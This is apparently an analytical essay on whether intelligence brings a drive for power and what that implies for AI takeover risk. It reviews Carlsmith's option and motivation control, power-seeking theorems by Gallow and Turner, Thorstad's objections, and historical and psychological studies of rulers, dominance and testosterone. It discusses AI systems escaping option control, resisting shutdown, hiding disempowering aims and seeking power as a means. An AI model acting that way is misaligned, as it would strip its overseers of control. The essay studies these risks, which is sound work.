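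He thinks it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system would be in this position, especially if AI improves very quickly. But he thinks this is far from certain, because slightly weaker systems would already exist, and people could use them to strengthen computer security and watch for misbehaviour. If takeover is difficult, one has to examine the AI's options and motives in detail.

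Carlsmith calls shaping an agent's options "option control" and shaping what it wants "motivation control". Societies use both to restrain people. He notes that we make crimes hard to get away with and also teach children that crime is wrong. LeCun's contented staff members work under both kinds of control, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about what they would do if option control failed. A very capable AI might be able to escape option control.

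### What restraint reveals about motives

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to estimate roughly how weak that evidence is. Suppose a person has never tried to seize power. Perhaps her motives hold her back and would do so even if success were easy, or perhaps her options have been too poor to tempt her. We start by assigning the two explanations equal probability.

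Under ordinary conditions, restraint is very likely on either explanation. Say that it is 99% likely if motives explain it and 95% likely if poor options do, since a few people will try against bad odds. After observing restraint, our belief that her motives explain it should be

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 0.51

Our belief that her motives hold her back has risen from 50% to 51%. Suppose instead that we see her pass up power she could have taken with impunity. If her motives hold her back, this might be 90% likely, because people with scruples sometimes give in. If only poor options held her back before, it might be 40% likely, because she may not want what is on offer or may suspect a trap. Our belief in her motives then rises from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.40), or 69%.

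These probabilities are invented, but their ratio is what matters. Ordinary restraint is only 1.04 times as likely on one explanation as on the other, while restraint under impunity is 2.25 times as likely. About twenty independent observations of ordinary restraint would therefore provide as much evidence as one observation of restraint under impunity. Watching one person for twenty years would not provide them, because the same lack of opportunity could explain the person's restraint in every year.

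An attempt to seize power would be more informative than restraint. On the same figures, an attempt under ordinary conditions is 1% likely if her motives hold her back and 5% likely if they do not, so seeing one should cut our belief that they hold her back from 50% to 17%. We can therefore learn more about people from a few coups or frauds they commit than we did from their long periods of good behaviour.

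The best human evidence on motives therefore comes from cases where people could take power without much fear of the consequences, in laboratory experiments or in office. But a trained system might lack the scruples people show in these cases.

### Gallow's random desires

Some philosophers think that instrumental convergence predicts little about AI, even when an AI could gain power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help with many of his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money.

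Some people reply that a superintelligent system would acquire power at a lower cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the system's costs will be low is assuming something about its desires. This is a fair point about costs, but it does not apply to the chance of success. The employee's chance could rise from 50% to 99% because she became a better hacker, while her desires stayed the same.

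Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Like Tarsney, he assigns desires at random, but he lets Sia care about her own actions as well as their results. For example, she may want to calculate digits of pi but dislike interrupting that work to take over the planet. Gallow proves that, for any two plans, her desires are equally likely to favour either one.

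Gallow finds that Sia's choices do lean in certain directions when she has more than two options. If her desires for the various possible worlds follow bell curves with the same average and spread, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many simple cases, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. She also leans towards acts that allow her more choices later. In Gallow's example of this last tendency, Sia can take a prize each day or wait for the next one. She will very probably wait on the first day, because many of her possible plans involve waiting and only one involves taking the first prize.

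This is weaker than a drive for power. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she faces the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices. So valuing further choices is not the same as valuing survival. Gallow also finds no general tendency to acquire resources or technology. Better technology may even make the future less predictable, which would count against acquiring it.

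A reader of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that the proof about pairs of plans addresses the wrong question. Random desires may favour a plan made up of a million small changes to the world as often as one that begins by improving technology and then makes larger changes. But if most of the best plans begin by improving technology, Sia will probably begin that way too. Similarly, each of 1,000 lottery tickets is equally likely to win, but someone who holds 900 of them will probably win.

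Gallow had already told the same reader, in reply to an earlier comment, that more plans begin by gaining power, which favours such plans, but that they may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He said he did not know which effect would be stronger. His reply makes it uncertain whether Sia would seek power, and gives little reason to be confident that she would not.

Another of his results, which can be read as a warning, is that if Sia has *n* possible acts and random desires, the probability that she chooses any particular act is at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. If she has three acts and one is a takeover, she would choose the takeover at least 25% of the time. With ten acts the minimum falls to 0.2%. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, and many people would say the same of 25%.

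Other philosophers also question Bostrom's argument. Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs to explain what it means for an action to "promote" a goal.

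Gallow concludes that we need empirical work on what AI systems will want, if they want anything. People's desires, at least, are not random, since few of us would choose Russian roulette for the sake of the choices that might follow.

### Turner's theorems and Thorstad's objections

The best-known mathematical results on power-seeking come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for moving, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state *s* as

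POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient agents. V\* is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, with later rewards counting for less. R(*s*) is the reward in *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over many possible reward functions. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

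In the paper's main example, an agent can shut down or enter a room on the left or on the right. Every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent shuts down, it stays in one state forever and receives 1/2 on average. If it enters the room on the right, it can stay in the better of two states and receives 2/3 on average. The agent has more power in that room than after shutting down because it can choose where to stay.

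Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking a reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. They prove that, in environments with the right kind of symmetry, at least half of the shuffled versions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli later raised the figure to at least three-quarters for a small example, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). More symmetry strengthens the tendency. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

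The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such theorems show that AI is dangerous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he argues that the case for catastrophe requires many agents to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and the theorems do not show that they would. Thorstad says he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

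Thorstad assumes that he would get away with it, so his example is about motives and not fear of prison. He is claiming to be the employee with strong scruples. That may be true, but people sometimes misjudge what they would do if they could not be punished, and his testimony is no substitute for observing how people behave.

His most damaging objection to the theorems replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. We could then conclude that offering an AI Dreamland would make it safe, which few people would believe. Or we could say that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same, but then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour. The objection does not apply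 to the top two rows of Tarsney's table, which compare sets of lotteries without counting or relabelling anything.

Thorstad also denies that we can learn what an agent could easily have wanted by shuffling its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at minus 100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have had those values, because he learned his own from other people and from experience. A system trained on a great deal of human writing might likewise be unlikely to acquire harmful values, however many of them we can list.

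Changing Thorstad's mind would take evidence about how AI systems learn values and how badly that learning can go wrong. He grants that training sometimes produces unintended goals, as when a game-playing agent collected keys instead of opening chests. But he thinks the known examples are far too mild and come mostly from simple systems. He reports asking GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. This is weak evidence of safety because, as Thorstad observes elsewhere in the paper, a system that aimed to disempower humanity would have no reason to tell us.

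### Turner's change of mind

Turner has become a sharp critic of his own theorems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites both papers as examples. Drawing on work by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, he compares such arguments with a mistaken prediction about neural networks. Networks trained to add four-digit numbers can add numbers they have not seen, even though the overwhelming majority of functions that fit their training examples give wrong answers on new ones. Counting functions would predict that these networks fail. Training does not pick a function at random, and Turner sees no reason to think that it picks goals at random either.

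He now holds that convergence always depends on an agent's psychology, by which he means whatever determines how it chooses between plans. The world determines which plans are possible and how much success an agent must give up to act safely, but whether the agent accepts that sacrifice depends on its psychology. For example, a candidate who could win an election by fraud but would probably lose it honestly faces the same facts whether or not she is willing to cheat.

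This view does not imply that AI will be safe. Turner worries about people turning models into autonomous agents and giving them large projects, and his argument excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. When asked about long training that rewards a system for achieving outcomes, he replied that if "you train for agency, you might well get agency". This exception is large because AI companies, as Carlsmith notes, are trying to build systems that can do the work of skilled employees.

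Turner wants researchers to test trained models for power-seeking and to study the kinds of behaviour that training tends to produce. He does not rule out evidence about humans. The strongest argument he knows for expecting AI systems to care about their own reward is that human brains also learn from reward and often come to care about something close to it. But he objects to analogies made without explaining why the same causes would operate in both cases.

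## Estimates of rulers' intelligence from biographies and tests

Patel gave no data to support his suspicion that intelligence correlates only weakly with extreme power. The correlation is hard to measure because most of history's rulers died before intelligence tests existed. Some psychologists instead use historiometry, the statistical study of historical people through ratings based on their biographies. According to McCann and Fiorito's *An “American Galton”* (2025), the biologist Frederick Adams Woods proposed the word in 1909.

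### How Cox rated Napoleon

The best-known historiometric study is the second volume of *Genetic studies of genius* (Cox, 1926), in which the psychologist Catharine Cox estimated the IQs of 301 eminent people from the 15th to the 19th century. She chose the most famous names from a previously published list. According to Nautilus, 192 were creators, such as Newton and Beethoven, and 109 were leaders, such as Napoleon and Lincoln.

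Cox compiled a chronology of what each person had achieved in childhood and youth. Raters compared the person's age at each achievement with the age at which an ordinary child would manage it. The IQ was 100 times the person's mental age divided by their actual age (Simonton, 2006, *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*). If Napoleon at ten could do what most children can do at thirteen and a half, his IQ was 135.

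Three raters read the record of Napoleon's early life, which consisted largely of school anecdotes and teachers' recollections. Their combined IQ estimate was 135 for the years up to 17 and 140 for the years from 17 to 26, according to *What Was Napoleon's IQ*, a page from RIOT IQ, a company that sells IQ tests. The averages for all 301 people were 135 and 145, so Napoleon was about average for the group. The estimate of 140 cannot be a literal ratio of mental age to actual age, because it would give Napoleon a mental age of 35 when he was 25, and adults do not keep gaining ability year by year as children do.

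Cox also scored how reliable each record was. Napoleon's received 0.60, which was high for the study. A rater who finds little about a boy's childhood has little reason to place him far above average, so thin records tend to produce low estimates. Cox therefore applied a correction that raised the scores. Simonton lists the results for the eight American presidents in her sample, including these four:

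| President | Birth to 17, raw | Birth to 17, corrected | 18 to 26, raw | 18 to 26, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 125 | 130 | 135 | 140 |
| Madison | 120 | 150 | 135 | 160 |
| Lincoln | 125 | 145 | 140 | 150 |
| Grant | 110 | 115 | 125 | 130 |

The correction adds 5 points to Washington's childhood score and 30 to Madison's, which moves Madison from 5 points behind Washington to 20 points ahead. This change doesn't reflect any new information about either man. Simonton suspects that the corrected scores may be too high.

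*The Theory of Multiple Intelligences* (Multiple Intelligences Oasis, 2020) reports that, among Cox's occupations, soldiers had the lowest estimated IQs, scientists and philosophers were near the top, and statesmen were in between. This order fits the claim that the powerful are seldom the cleverest, but the method favours people whose talents show early and on paper. A boy with a gift for command has few chances to show it until he leads men, whereas a future philosopher may leave behind precocious essays.

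Cox's figures also depend on which stories survive. People collect anecdotes about a general's schooldays after he has won his battles, and he may help them do so. According to Faherty's *Political brilliance and the power of self-promotion*, Napoleon deliberately promoted his own reputation for genius. An equally promising officer who died at 24 would have left no anecdotes and would not be on Cox's list.

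Within the list, estimated IQ and eminence correlated at only 0.25, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. A later analysis of 282 of the same people, *Eminence, IQ, Physical and Mental Health, and Achievement Domain*, also found that eminence rises with IQ. Simonton nevertheless calls the link between IQ and genius small, and thinks it depends heavily on traits such as persistence. But everyone Cox studied was famous, so the link may look weaker in this group than it would among people in general.

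### American presidents

Simonton used two other measures to extend Cox's estimates from eight presidents to all 42 men who had held the office by 2006. The first was Intellectual Brilliance, a score he had developed in *Presidential personality* (Simonton, 1986). He took descriptions of 39 presidents from biographies, removed identifying details, and had judges rate each man on 300 adjectives, 110 of which produced reliable ratings. Presidents rated as "wise" also tended to be rated as "curious", "inventive" and "insightful", and Intellectual Brilliance summarises this cluster. The second measure was Openness to Experience, a personality trait that covers curiosity about ideas, art and feelings. Experts on individual presidents had provided usable ratings for 31 of them.

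Brilliance correlated at between 0.70 and 0.82 with Cox's various IQ scores and at 0.69 with Openness. Simonton treated all of these as signs of the same underlying ability and used the scores he had to predict the missing ones, so 34 of his 42 IQs are statistical estimates of what Cox would have found. The figures for George W. Bush rest on a single Openness score. It came mainly from two authors who had read biographies of him, because the biographers they first approached did not return the questionnaires. His estimated IQ runs from 111 to 138.5, depending on which of Cox's four scores is being predicted. The averages for all the presidents run from 121 to 147. Even the lowest average is well above the population average of 100, but the range is too wide to rank presidents against groups such as professors.

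Simonton then compared the estimates with ratings of presidential performance from 12 surveys and polls, mostly of historians and political scientists. Brilliance correlated with performance at 0.56. Openness and the four IQ scores had correlations of 0.31 to 0.35 with performance, so each accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

Simonton takes Brilliance's higher correlation with performance as a reason to prefer it as a predictor, but biographers' knowledge of how a presidency turned out may have inflated that correlation. They may call a successful president wise and a failed one dull, and removing the president's name from the description does not remove that judgement. Cox's scores concern early life, so success in office is less likely to have influenced them, and their correlation with performance is lower. However, predicted scores are less accurate than measured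 ones, which would also lower the correlation.

Simonton reports that highly intelligent presidents were much less likely to win by a landslide. His lecture slides, published by UC Davis (2015), likewise link brilliance to greatness but also to less electoral success. This might mean that voters distrust intellectuals. However, the comparison includes only men who became president, so it cannot show whether brilliance helps or hurts someone's chances of becoming president.

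Other ratings suggest that intelligence is only one of several useful traits. History News Network describes a survey of experts in which brighter presidents generally did better, but Andrew Jackson and Harry Truman succeeded despite low ratings for intellect. Assertiveness predicted success best, and the average president is more assertive than eight in ten Americans.

### The Nuremberg defendants

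Very few people who have held extreme power have taken an intelligence test whose results are public. The main exceptions are the Nazi leaders whom the Allies tried at Nuremberg. Douglas Kelley, a US Army psychiatrist, led their psychological examinations, with the psychologist Gustave Gilbert as his assistant and translator, according to Discover's *Rorschach Tests at the Nuremberg Trials*.

The defendants took a German adaptation of the Wechsler-Bellevue, then one of the most widely used IQ tests. An examiner gives one person at a time a series of questions and puzzles, then calculates their IQ by comparing their score with those of other people of about the same age. The 21 defendants tested averaged 128, according to The Vintage News (2016). That was the threshold for the top band, "very superior", which about 2.2% of the population reached. Hjalmar Schacht scored 143, Arthur Seyss-Inquart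 141, Hermann Göring 138 and Albert Speer 128. Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, scored 124, according to Famous Trials. Gilbert found Rudolf Hess's intelligence normal and in some respects above average, according to the tribunal record on PHDN.

These scores come from a test, so a flattering biographer could not have raised them. But the test's norms came from Americans, and translating a question can make it easier or harder. The average of 128 could therefore be several points too high or too low.

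Within the group, higher scores did not go with greater power. Schacht, a banker whom Hitler had dismissed from the government during the war, outscored Göring, for years Hitler's designated successor. The defendants partly resemble LeCun's clever staff members who work for a less clever boss, since all of them had served Hitler. But nobody tested Hitler, so we do not know whether he was less clever than they were, and the defendants wanted a great deal of power for themselves.

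The tests had no comparison group. Most of the defendants had been ministers, diplomats, senior officers or officials, and such careers select for education and competence in any modern state. Ministers in a democratic government might have scored just as high, as might many German engineers and doctors who never sought office. The scores are good evidence that the men who ran Nazi Germany were not stupid, but they cannot show how these men differed from equally able people who stayed out of politics.

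### Rulers who did not compete for the post

Presidents and ministers usually have to want office to get it. If abler presidents perform better, the reason may be their ability or the drive that helped them get elected. Hereditary monarchs are a useful comparison because they inherited the throne whether or not they were able or ambitious. Any link between their ability and their success is therefore unlikely to come from a contest that selected for both traits.

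Woods began the study of monarchs with *Mental and Moral Heredity in Royalty* (1906), in which he graded 832 members of European royal families from 1 to 10 for intellect and for morality. He worked mainly from biographical dictionaries and concluded that heredity was the main cause of both. McCann and Fiorito describe him as a committed eugenicist who wanted to prove that heredity matters far more than environment. The statistician Udny Yule called Woods's dismissal of environment "extreme and untenable".

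The psychologist Edward Thorndike checked the grades in 1936. His student Edith Osburn spent about eight weeks reading the entries in Woods's six dictionaries, then reread them all and graded the intellect and morality of more than 300 of the same people. Five other assistants independently did the same. Different graders' marks for intellect, including Woods's own, correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 (Ottinger and Voigtländer 2020, a first version of *History's Masters*). The average correlation between the two raters who assessed character traits in Cox's study was only 0.53.

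Thorndike's check shows that Woods did not invent his grades, but it cannot show that the grades are right. All seven graders read the same dictionary entries, so they were all exposed to any flattery in them. Each grader also judged intellect and morality from the same few pages, so a good general impression of a king could raise both marks and make clever royals look virtuous. Morality in this sense is also different from restraint, since a king could be a kind and faithful husband and still want his neighbour's provinces.

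In *The Influence of Monarchs* (1913), Woods tested whether countries did better under able rulers. He graded the rulers of more than 300 reigns as able, incapable or in between, graded the condition of each country in the same way, and found a correlation of about 0.65 between the two. McCann and Fiorito note that he had no strict scheme for turning historians' adjectives into grades, which left him a lot of discretion. Asdell (1948) describes the highest grade on Woods's earlier scale as the one for the most intelligent or successful rulers. If success alone could earn a ruler a high grade for intellect, the grading itself produced part of the link between intellect and success.

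In a 1984 study of 342 European monarchs, Simonton found that intelligence correlated at 0.32 with eminence and at 0.67 with leadership. The correlation with leadership is much higher than any he found for presidents' IQs. Monarchs may well have varied more in ability than presidents, since no election had screened out the less intelligent ones. But Simonton's ratings also came from biographical sources, so they may be contaminated in the same way as Woods's.

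*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) uses inbreeding to reduce this problem. European dynasties intermarried for centuries, and nobody then knew that inbreeding lowers mental ability on average, so it worked somewhat like a lottery that made some heirs abler than others. Carlos II of Spain, who was as inbred as a child of siblings, did not talk until he was four, and Spain declined during his reign. Carlos III, who was far less inbred, was one of the most successful rulers of his generation.

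Ottinger and Voigtländer started from Woods's grades for 339 reigns, in which he rated 123 rulers as capable, 128 as incapable and 88 as neither. They used only the differences in ability that inbreeding predicts, so that a historian's admiration for a winner could not create the result. They also measured success by changes in territory and urban population, which leave less room for opinion than Woods's grades. An increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's ability led to 16% more territory and a 14% larger urban population. Where parliaments or other institutions limited the monarch's power, ability made almost no difference.

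The design depends on rulers having been chosen by birth, which was not always true. In their 2020 version, Ottinger and Voigtländer could confirm that the throne had passed by strict birth order in only slightly more than half of the reigns with available information, and in less than half in England, Denmark, Russia and Sweden. The results held when they excluded the other reigns. Missing records are a harder problem. Woods collected information on 368 reigns but left some ungraded, especially early and short ones, and kings who lost their thrones within a year may have been less able than most.

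These results support the claim that intelligence brings power, at least for someone who already rules with few constraints. They may also be evidence about the desire for power. Capable monarchs took part in fewer international wars but won a larger share of their battles and gained more land. They may have wanted conquest less, or they may have wanted it just as much and been better at recognising which wars they would lose. Carlsmith's account of incentives would predict the same behaviour in the second case, because a ruler who can judge the chance of success will pass up bad gambles and take good ones. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the number of wars a monarch fought.

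### Able, but seldom the ablest

By all of these estimates, people who rise to power are abler than average. The estimates also give some support to LeCun's and Patel's claim that the ablest people are usually doing something else. The best evidence for both points is still the Swedish army scores that Barak and Edelman cite, because the men took the test young, before anyone knew which of them would become mayors. Cox's ranking of occupations also supports both points, but it is much weaker evidence.

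Even if intelligence greatly helps people gain power, we should expect most rulers to be above average in intelligence but few to be among the most intelligent. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve and that each additional standard deviation doubles a person's chance of becoming a ruler. Someone three standard deviations above average is then eight times as likely to become a ruler as someone of average ability. But the average ruler would be only 0.69 standard deviations above the population average, an IQ of about 110, which is close to the figure for Swedish mayors. About 99 rulers in 100 would be below the three-standard-deviation mark, because so few people are above it.

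The same figures provide little evidence about whether ability creates the wish to rule. If able people are twice as likely to rule, that might be because they are twice as likely to try, or because they are half as likely to try but four times as likely to succeed when they do. Counting rulers and estimating their IQs would give the same result in both cases.

Studying the rulers' own ambitions would not solve the problem, because the way people reach office can create a link between ability and ambition that does not exist in the population. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 250 are both able and ambitious, 250 are only able, 250 are only ambitious and 250 are neither, so the two traits are unrelated. Suppose that everyone with at least one trait has a one-in-ten chance of office and everyone else has none. Of the 75 people who reach office, 50 are able and half of those are ambitious, while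 the other 25 are all ambitious. Someone who studied only these officeholders would wrongly conclude that ability makes people less ambitious.

Hereditary monarchs avoid this distortion because they did not gain the throne through intelligence or ambition, but for the same reason their accession is not evidence of whether they wanted it. To learn whether intelligence and ambition are correlated, researchers have to measure both in people who have not yet been selected for office, most of whom will never hold it.

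## Psychological and biological studies of dominance and prestige

Psychologists have measured ability and ambition in people who hold no office, and biologists have studied why people want rank. LeCun's argument depends on their findings, because he thinks that the wish to dominate comes from our evolution and that machines will not inherit it.

### The evolutionary argument

In a Scientific American essay, LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns and sharp claws, which help an animal survive without making it want to dominate. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain rank, and rank helped them reproduce, so we are used to finding intelligence and ambition together. AI never had to survive natural selection, so they argue that its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it. To show that intelligence and the drive to dominate are separate, they point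 out that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Presumably the two sexes are about equally clever, so intelligence cannot explain the difference. LeCun and Zador suspect that testosterone explains more of it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that in people, reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive. He thinks it is a mistake to confuse a circuit in the brain of one primate species with the nature of intelligence.

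Pinker has also joked that we already know of an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer, namely women. An essay on AI and self-preservation from Human Progress quotes the joke with approval, but adds in a footnote that women still want to stay alive and will not let anyone manipulate them into adopting different goals. Self-preservation and protecting one's goals from change are both on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. The evolutionary argument gives a reason to doubt that AI will want power for its own sake, but it does not affect the case that AI will want power as a means, which requires only a goal and the ability to plan.

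Pinker and Human Progress each have an answer to that case. Pinker thinks an AI clever enough to take over the world would not wreck it through an elementary misunderstanding of its instructions, because balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. But a system can only balance the goals it has. Pinker himself distinguishes being smart from wanting something, which implies that an AI that does not care about the people in its way will not start to care, however well it understands their objections.

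Human Progress argues that developers can give AI systems goals that are temporary and always subject to further instructions. A chess program tries to checkmate its opponent but will not resist if someone unplugs it one move before mate. This is a better answer, though it does not rely on evolution. It depends on developers keeping goals as narrow as a chess program's while they build agents to run long projects.

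### Dominance and prestige

LeCun and Pinker mostly discuss dominance, which is rank gained by force or intimidation. In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued that people also gain rank through prestige, which others grant freely to someone they admire or want to learn from. Dominance is common among animals, but prestige is probably unique to humans, because we learn so much by copying one another. Once our ancestors could learn from the best hunter in the group, they benefited from staying close to him, and they could gain his company by deferring to him.

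*Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference between dominance and prestige with two businessmen. Henry Ford II humiliated his employees and reminded those who contradicted him that his name was on the building. Warren Buffett trusts his executives, and business leaders travel to Nebraska for his advice. Some psychologists had argued that bullying cannot win lasting influence among adults, while others had argued that rank rests mainly on threats.

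To test these views, Cheng and colleagues put 191 students who did not know each other into 36 same-sex groups. The students imagined that they had crash-landed on the moon, and each privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by their usefulness for survival. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, with a $5 bonus for each member if the ranking scored well. Afterwards the students rated one another on statements such as "I am afraid of him/her" (for dominance) and "I respect and admire him/her" (for prestige). Two research assistants watched videos of the discussions and made their own ratings. Cheng and colleagues also measured influence directly by calculating how close the group's ranking came to each member's private one.

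| Correlation with | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as rated by the group | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, as rated by the research assistants | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's ranking to one's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Being liked by the group | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Dominance and prestige were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Both were correlated with influence, but only prestige was correlated with being liked. The results were nearly identical for men and women. In a second experiment, people who watched the videos while wearing an eye-tracker looked more at students high in either trait.

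The correlations with the group's decision are much weaker than those with reputation. Even these weaker correlations may overstate influence, because a student whose private ranking was already typical would end up close to the group's ranking without persuading anyone. The experiment also involved little intimidation, so it is better evidence about pushiness than about coercion. The average dominance score was 2.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, and students could do little to harm a stranger in 20 minutes. *Testing an Evo Psych theory outside of the lab* (Warren, 2019) reports that both kinds of hierarchy also appear in Cornish choirs and chess clubs, so the pattern seems to extend beyond laboratories.

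Prestige complicates LeCun's picture of AI as a contented subordinate. A system with no wish to intimidate anyone could still gain a great deal of influence, without seeking it, because people found its advice useful and began to defer to it. A system with other goals could then use that influence to pursue them.

### Status and reproduction

If natural selection gave people a desire for status, status should have helped our ancestors have children. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) tested this in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* by combining 288 results from 46 studies. They focused on nonindustrial societies because contraception and modern medicine have changed the relationship elsewhere. The studies measured men's status by physical strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and their reproductive success by measures such as the number of wives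 or surviving children.

The average correlation between men's status and reproductive success was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.31. Status therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in reproductive success. The correlation was almost the same for foragers and farmers, at 0.18 each. Von Rueden and Jaeggi had expected it to be weaker among foragers, many of whom have no chiefs and make decisions by consensus. The figure for herders was 0.29, but it rests on only 15 results. The source of a man's status, whether strength, hunting, wealth or politics, also made little difference.

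In other male primates, the link between rank and mating success was far stronger, at 0.80 on a statistical scale that stretches high correlations (equal to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66). One possible reason the link is weaker in humans is that people often band together against a bully. Prestige also matters much more in human groups, and a man can have it without monopolising anything.

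These results fit the view that selection favoured men who wanted status, though they do not establish it. Good health could be a confounder, since a healthy man may both hunt better and father more children. In addition, the studies measured how much status men had, which may not match how much they wanted.

If the evolutionary explanation is right, it is less reassuring than LeCun and Pinker suggest. Selection would have favoured the desire for status because status brought mates, allies and food, however a man obtained it. Evolution made people want status for its own sake, but a good enough planner could have sought it as a means to those benefits. Similarly, people enjoy finding things out, but a planner without curiosity would still gather the information it needed. A machine without the human desire for status may therefore still seek status because it is useful, provided that the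 machine's goals require people's help or resources.

### Trials of testosterone

LeCun and Zador's suggestion about testosterone is easier to test than most claims about evolution, because researchers can give people the hormone. Geniole, Bird and colleagues write in *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* that experiments removing and replacing testosterone show that it drives aggression in some animals. The evidence in people is weaker. *Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum Game after players’ status increases* cites a meta-analysis that found only a "weak positive relationship" between testosterone and human aggression, and describes the results from economic games as inconsistent.

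*Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial. The researchers gave 1,000 Canadian men aged 18 to 45 a nasal gel containing either testosterone or a placebo. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew which gel each man received. The testosterone dose raises levels in the blood by 60 to 80%. Half an hour later, the men played games with real money, in which they could share money, trust a stranger with it, reject an unfair offer, take a gamble or give to charity. They also chose between being paid for each correct answer and entering a tournament in which only the winner would earn more.

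Dreber and colleagues registered nine predictions before looking at the data, and the results supported none of them. Men given testosterone chose the tournament 1.9 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval −4.1 to 7.9). Men with dominant personalities did not respond more strongly to testosterone than other men. The eight simple comparisons give strong evidence against effects in the predicted direction larger than about 0.15 to 0.26 standard deviations, depending on the task.

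Several earlier findings thus failed to replicate. Smaller studies had reported that testosterone makes people take more risks, trust others less and return more of the money entrusted to them. Two had reported opposite effects on generosity in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split. The studies that reported significant effects had between 24 and 118 participants. Dreber and colleagues think that small samples and selective reporting may have produced many of these results.

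Trials of testosterone's effect on aggression also have mixed results. In *Exogenous Testosterone Enhances the Reactivity to Social Provocation in Males* (Wagels, Votinov and colleagues, 2018), 103 men received testosterone or a placebo, and those given testosterone reacted more strongly to provocation. *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males*, a review of trials, finds an increase overall, but many of the trials it lists found no effect. In a Finnish trial with 27 men, those on the placebo reported more anger and irritability than those on testosterone, perhaps because they expected the hormone to make them angry.

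None of the tasks in Dreber and colleagues' trial directly measured the desire for power, and a single dose cannot show what testosterone does in the womb or at puberty, when it may permanently shape the brain. LeCun and Zador could still be right about testosterone's role in evolution. But trials in adults give little support to the idea that the hormone turns ambition on and that a machine would therefore be safe simply because it lacks the hormone.

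### Intelligence and the wish for power

The link between intelligence and ambition matters more to LeCun's argument than testosterone does. Psychologists have studied it mostly with questionnaires about the "dark triad" of personality traits. These are narcissism (self-importance and entitlement), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends) and psychopathy (callousness, often combined with impulsiveness). In a 2013 meta-analysis, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues found almost no relationship between these traits and general intelligence. The results supported neither the stereotype of the evil genius nor the idea that less intelligent people manipulate others to compensate.

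Other researchers have studied social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups in society to stand above others. People who do well on ability tests tend to score slightly lower on it, if they differ at all. But this is an attitude to society and is weak evidence about personal ambition, because someone can believe firmly in hierarchy and be content with a place in the middle of it.

The psychologist David Winter came closer to measuring ambition itself. He scored American presidents' inaugural addresses by counting the passages that express a concern with having an impact on other people, controlling them or impressing them. He found that presidents with high scores were more likely to take the country to war and that historians tended to rate them as greater. The method can be used to study people who have died, and it does not rely on people's honesty about their motives. However,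 speechwriters and political fashion also shape inaugural addresses. Like Simonton's estimates, the scores cover only presidents, so they cannot show whether clever people in general want power more than others do.

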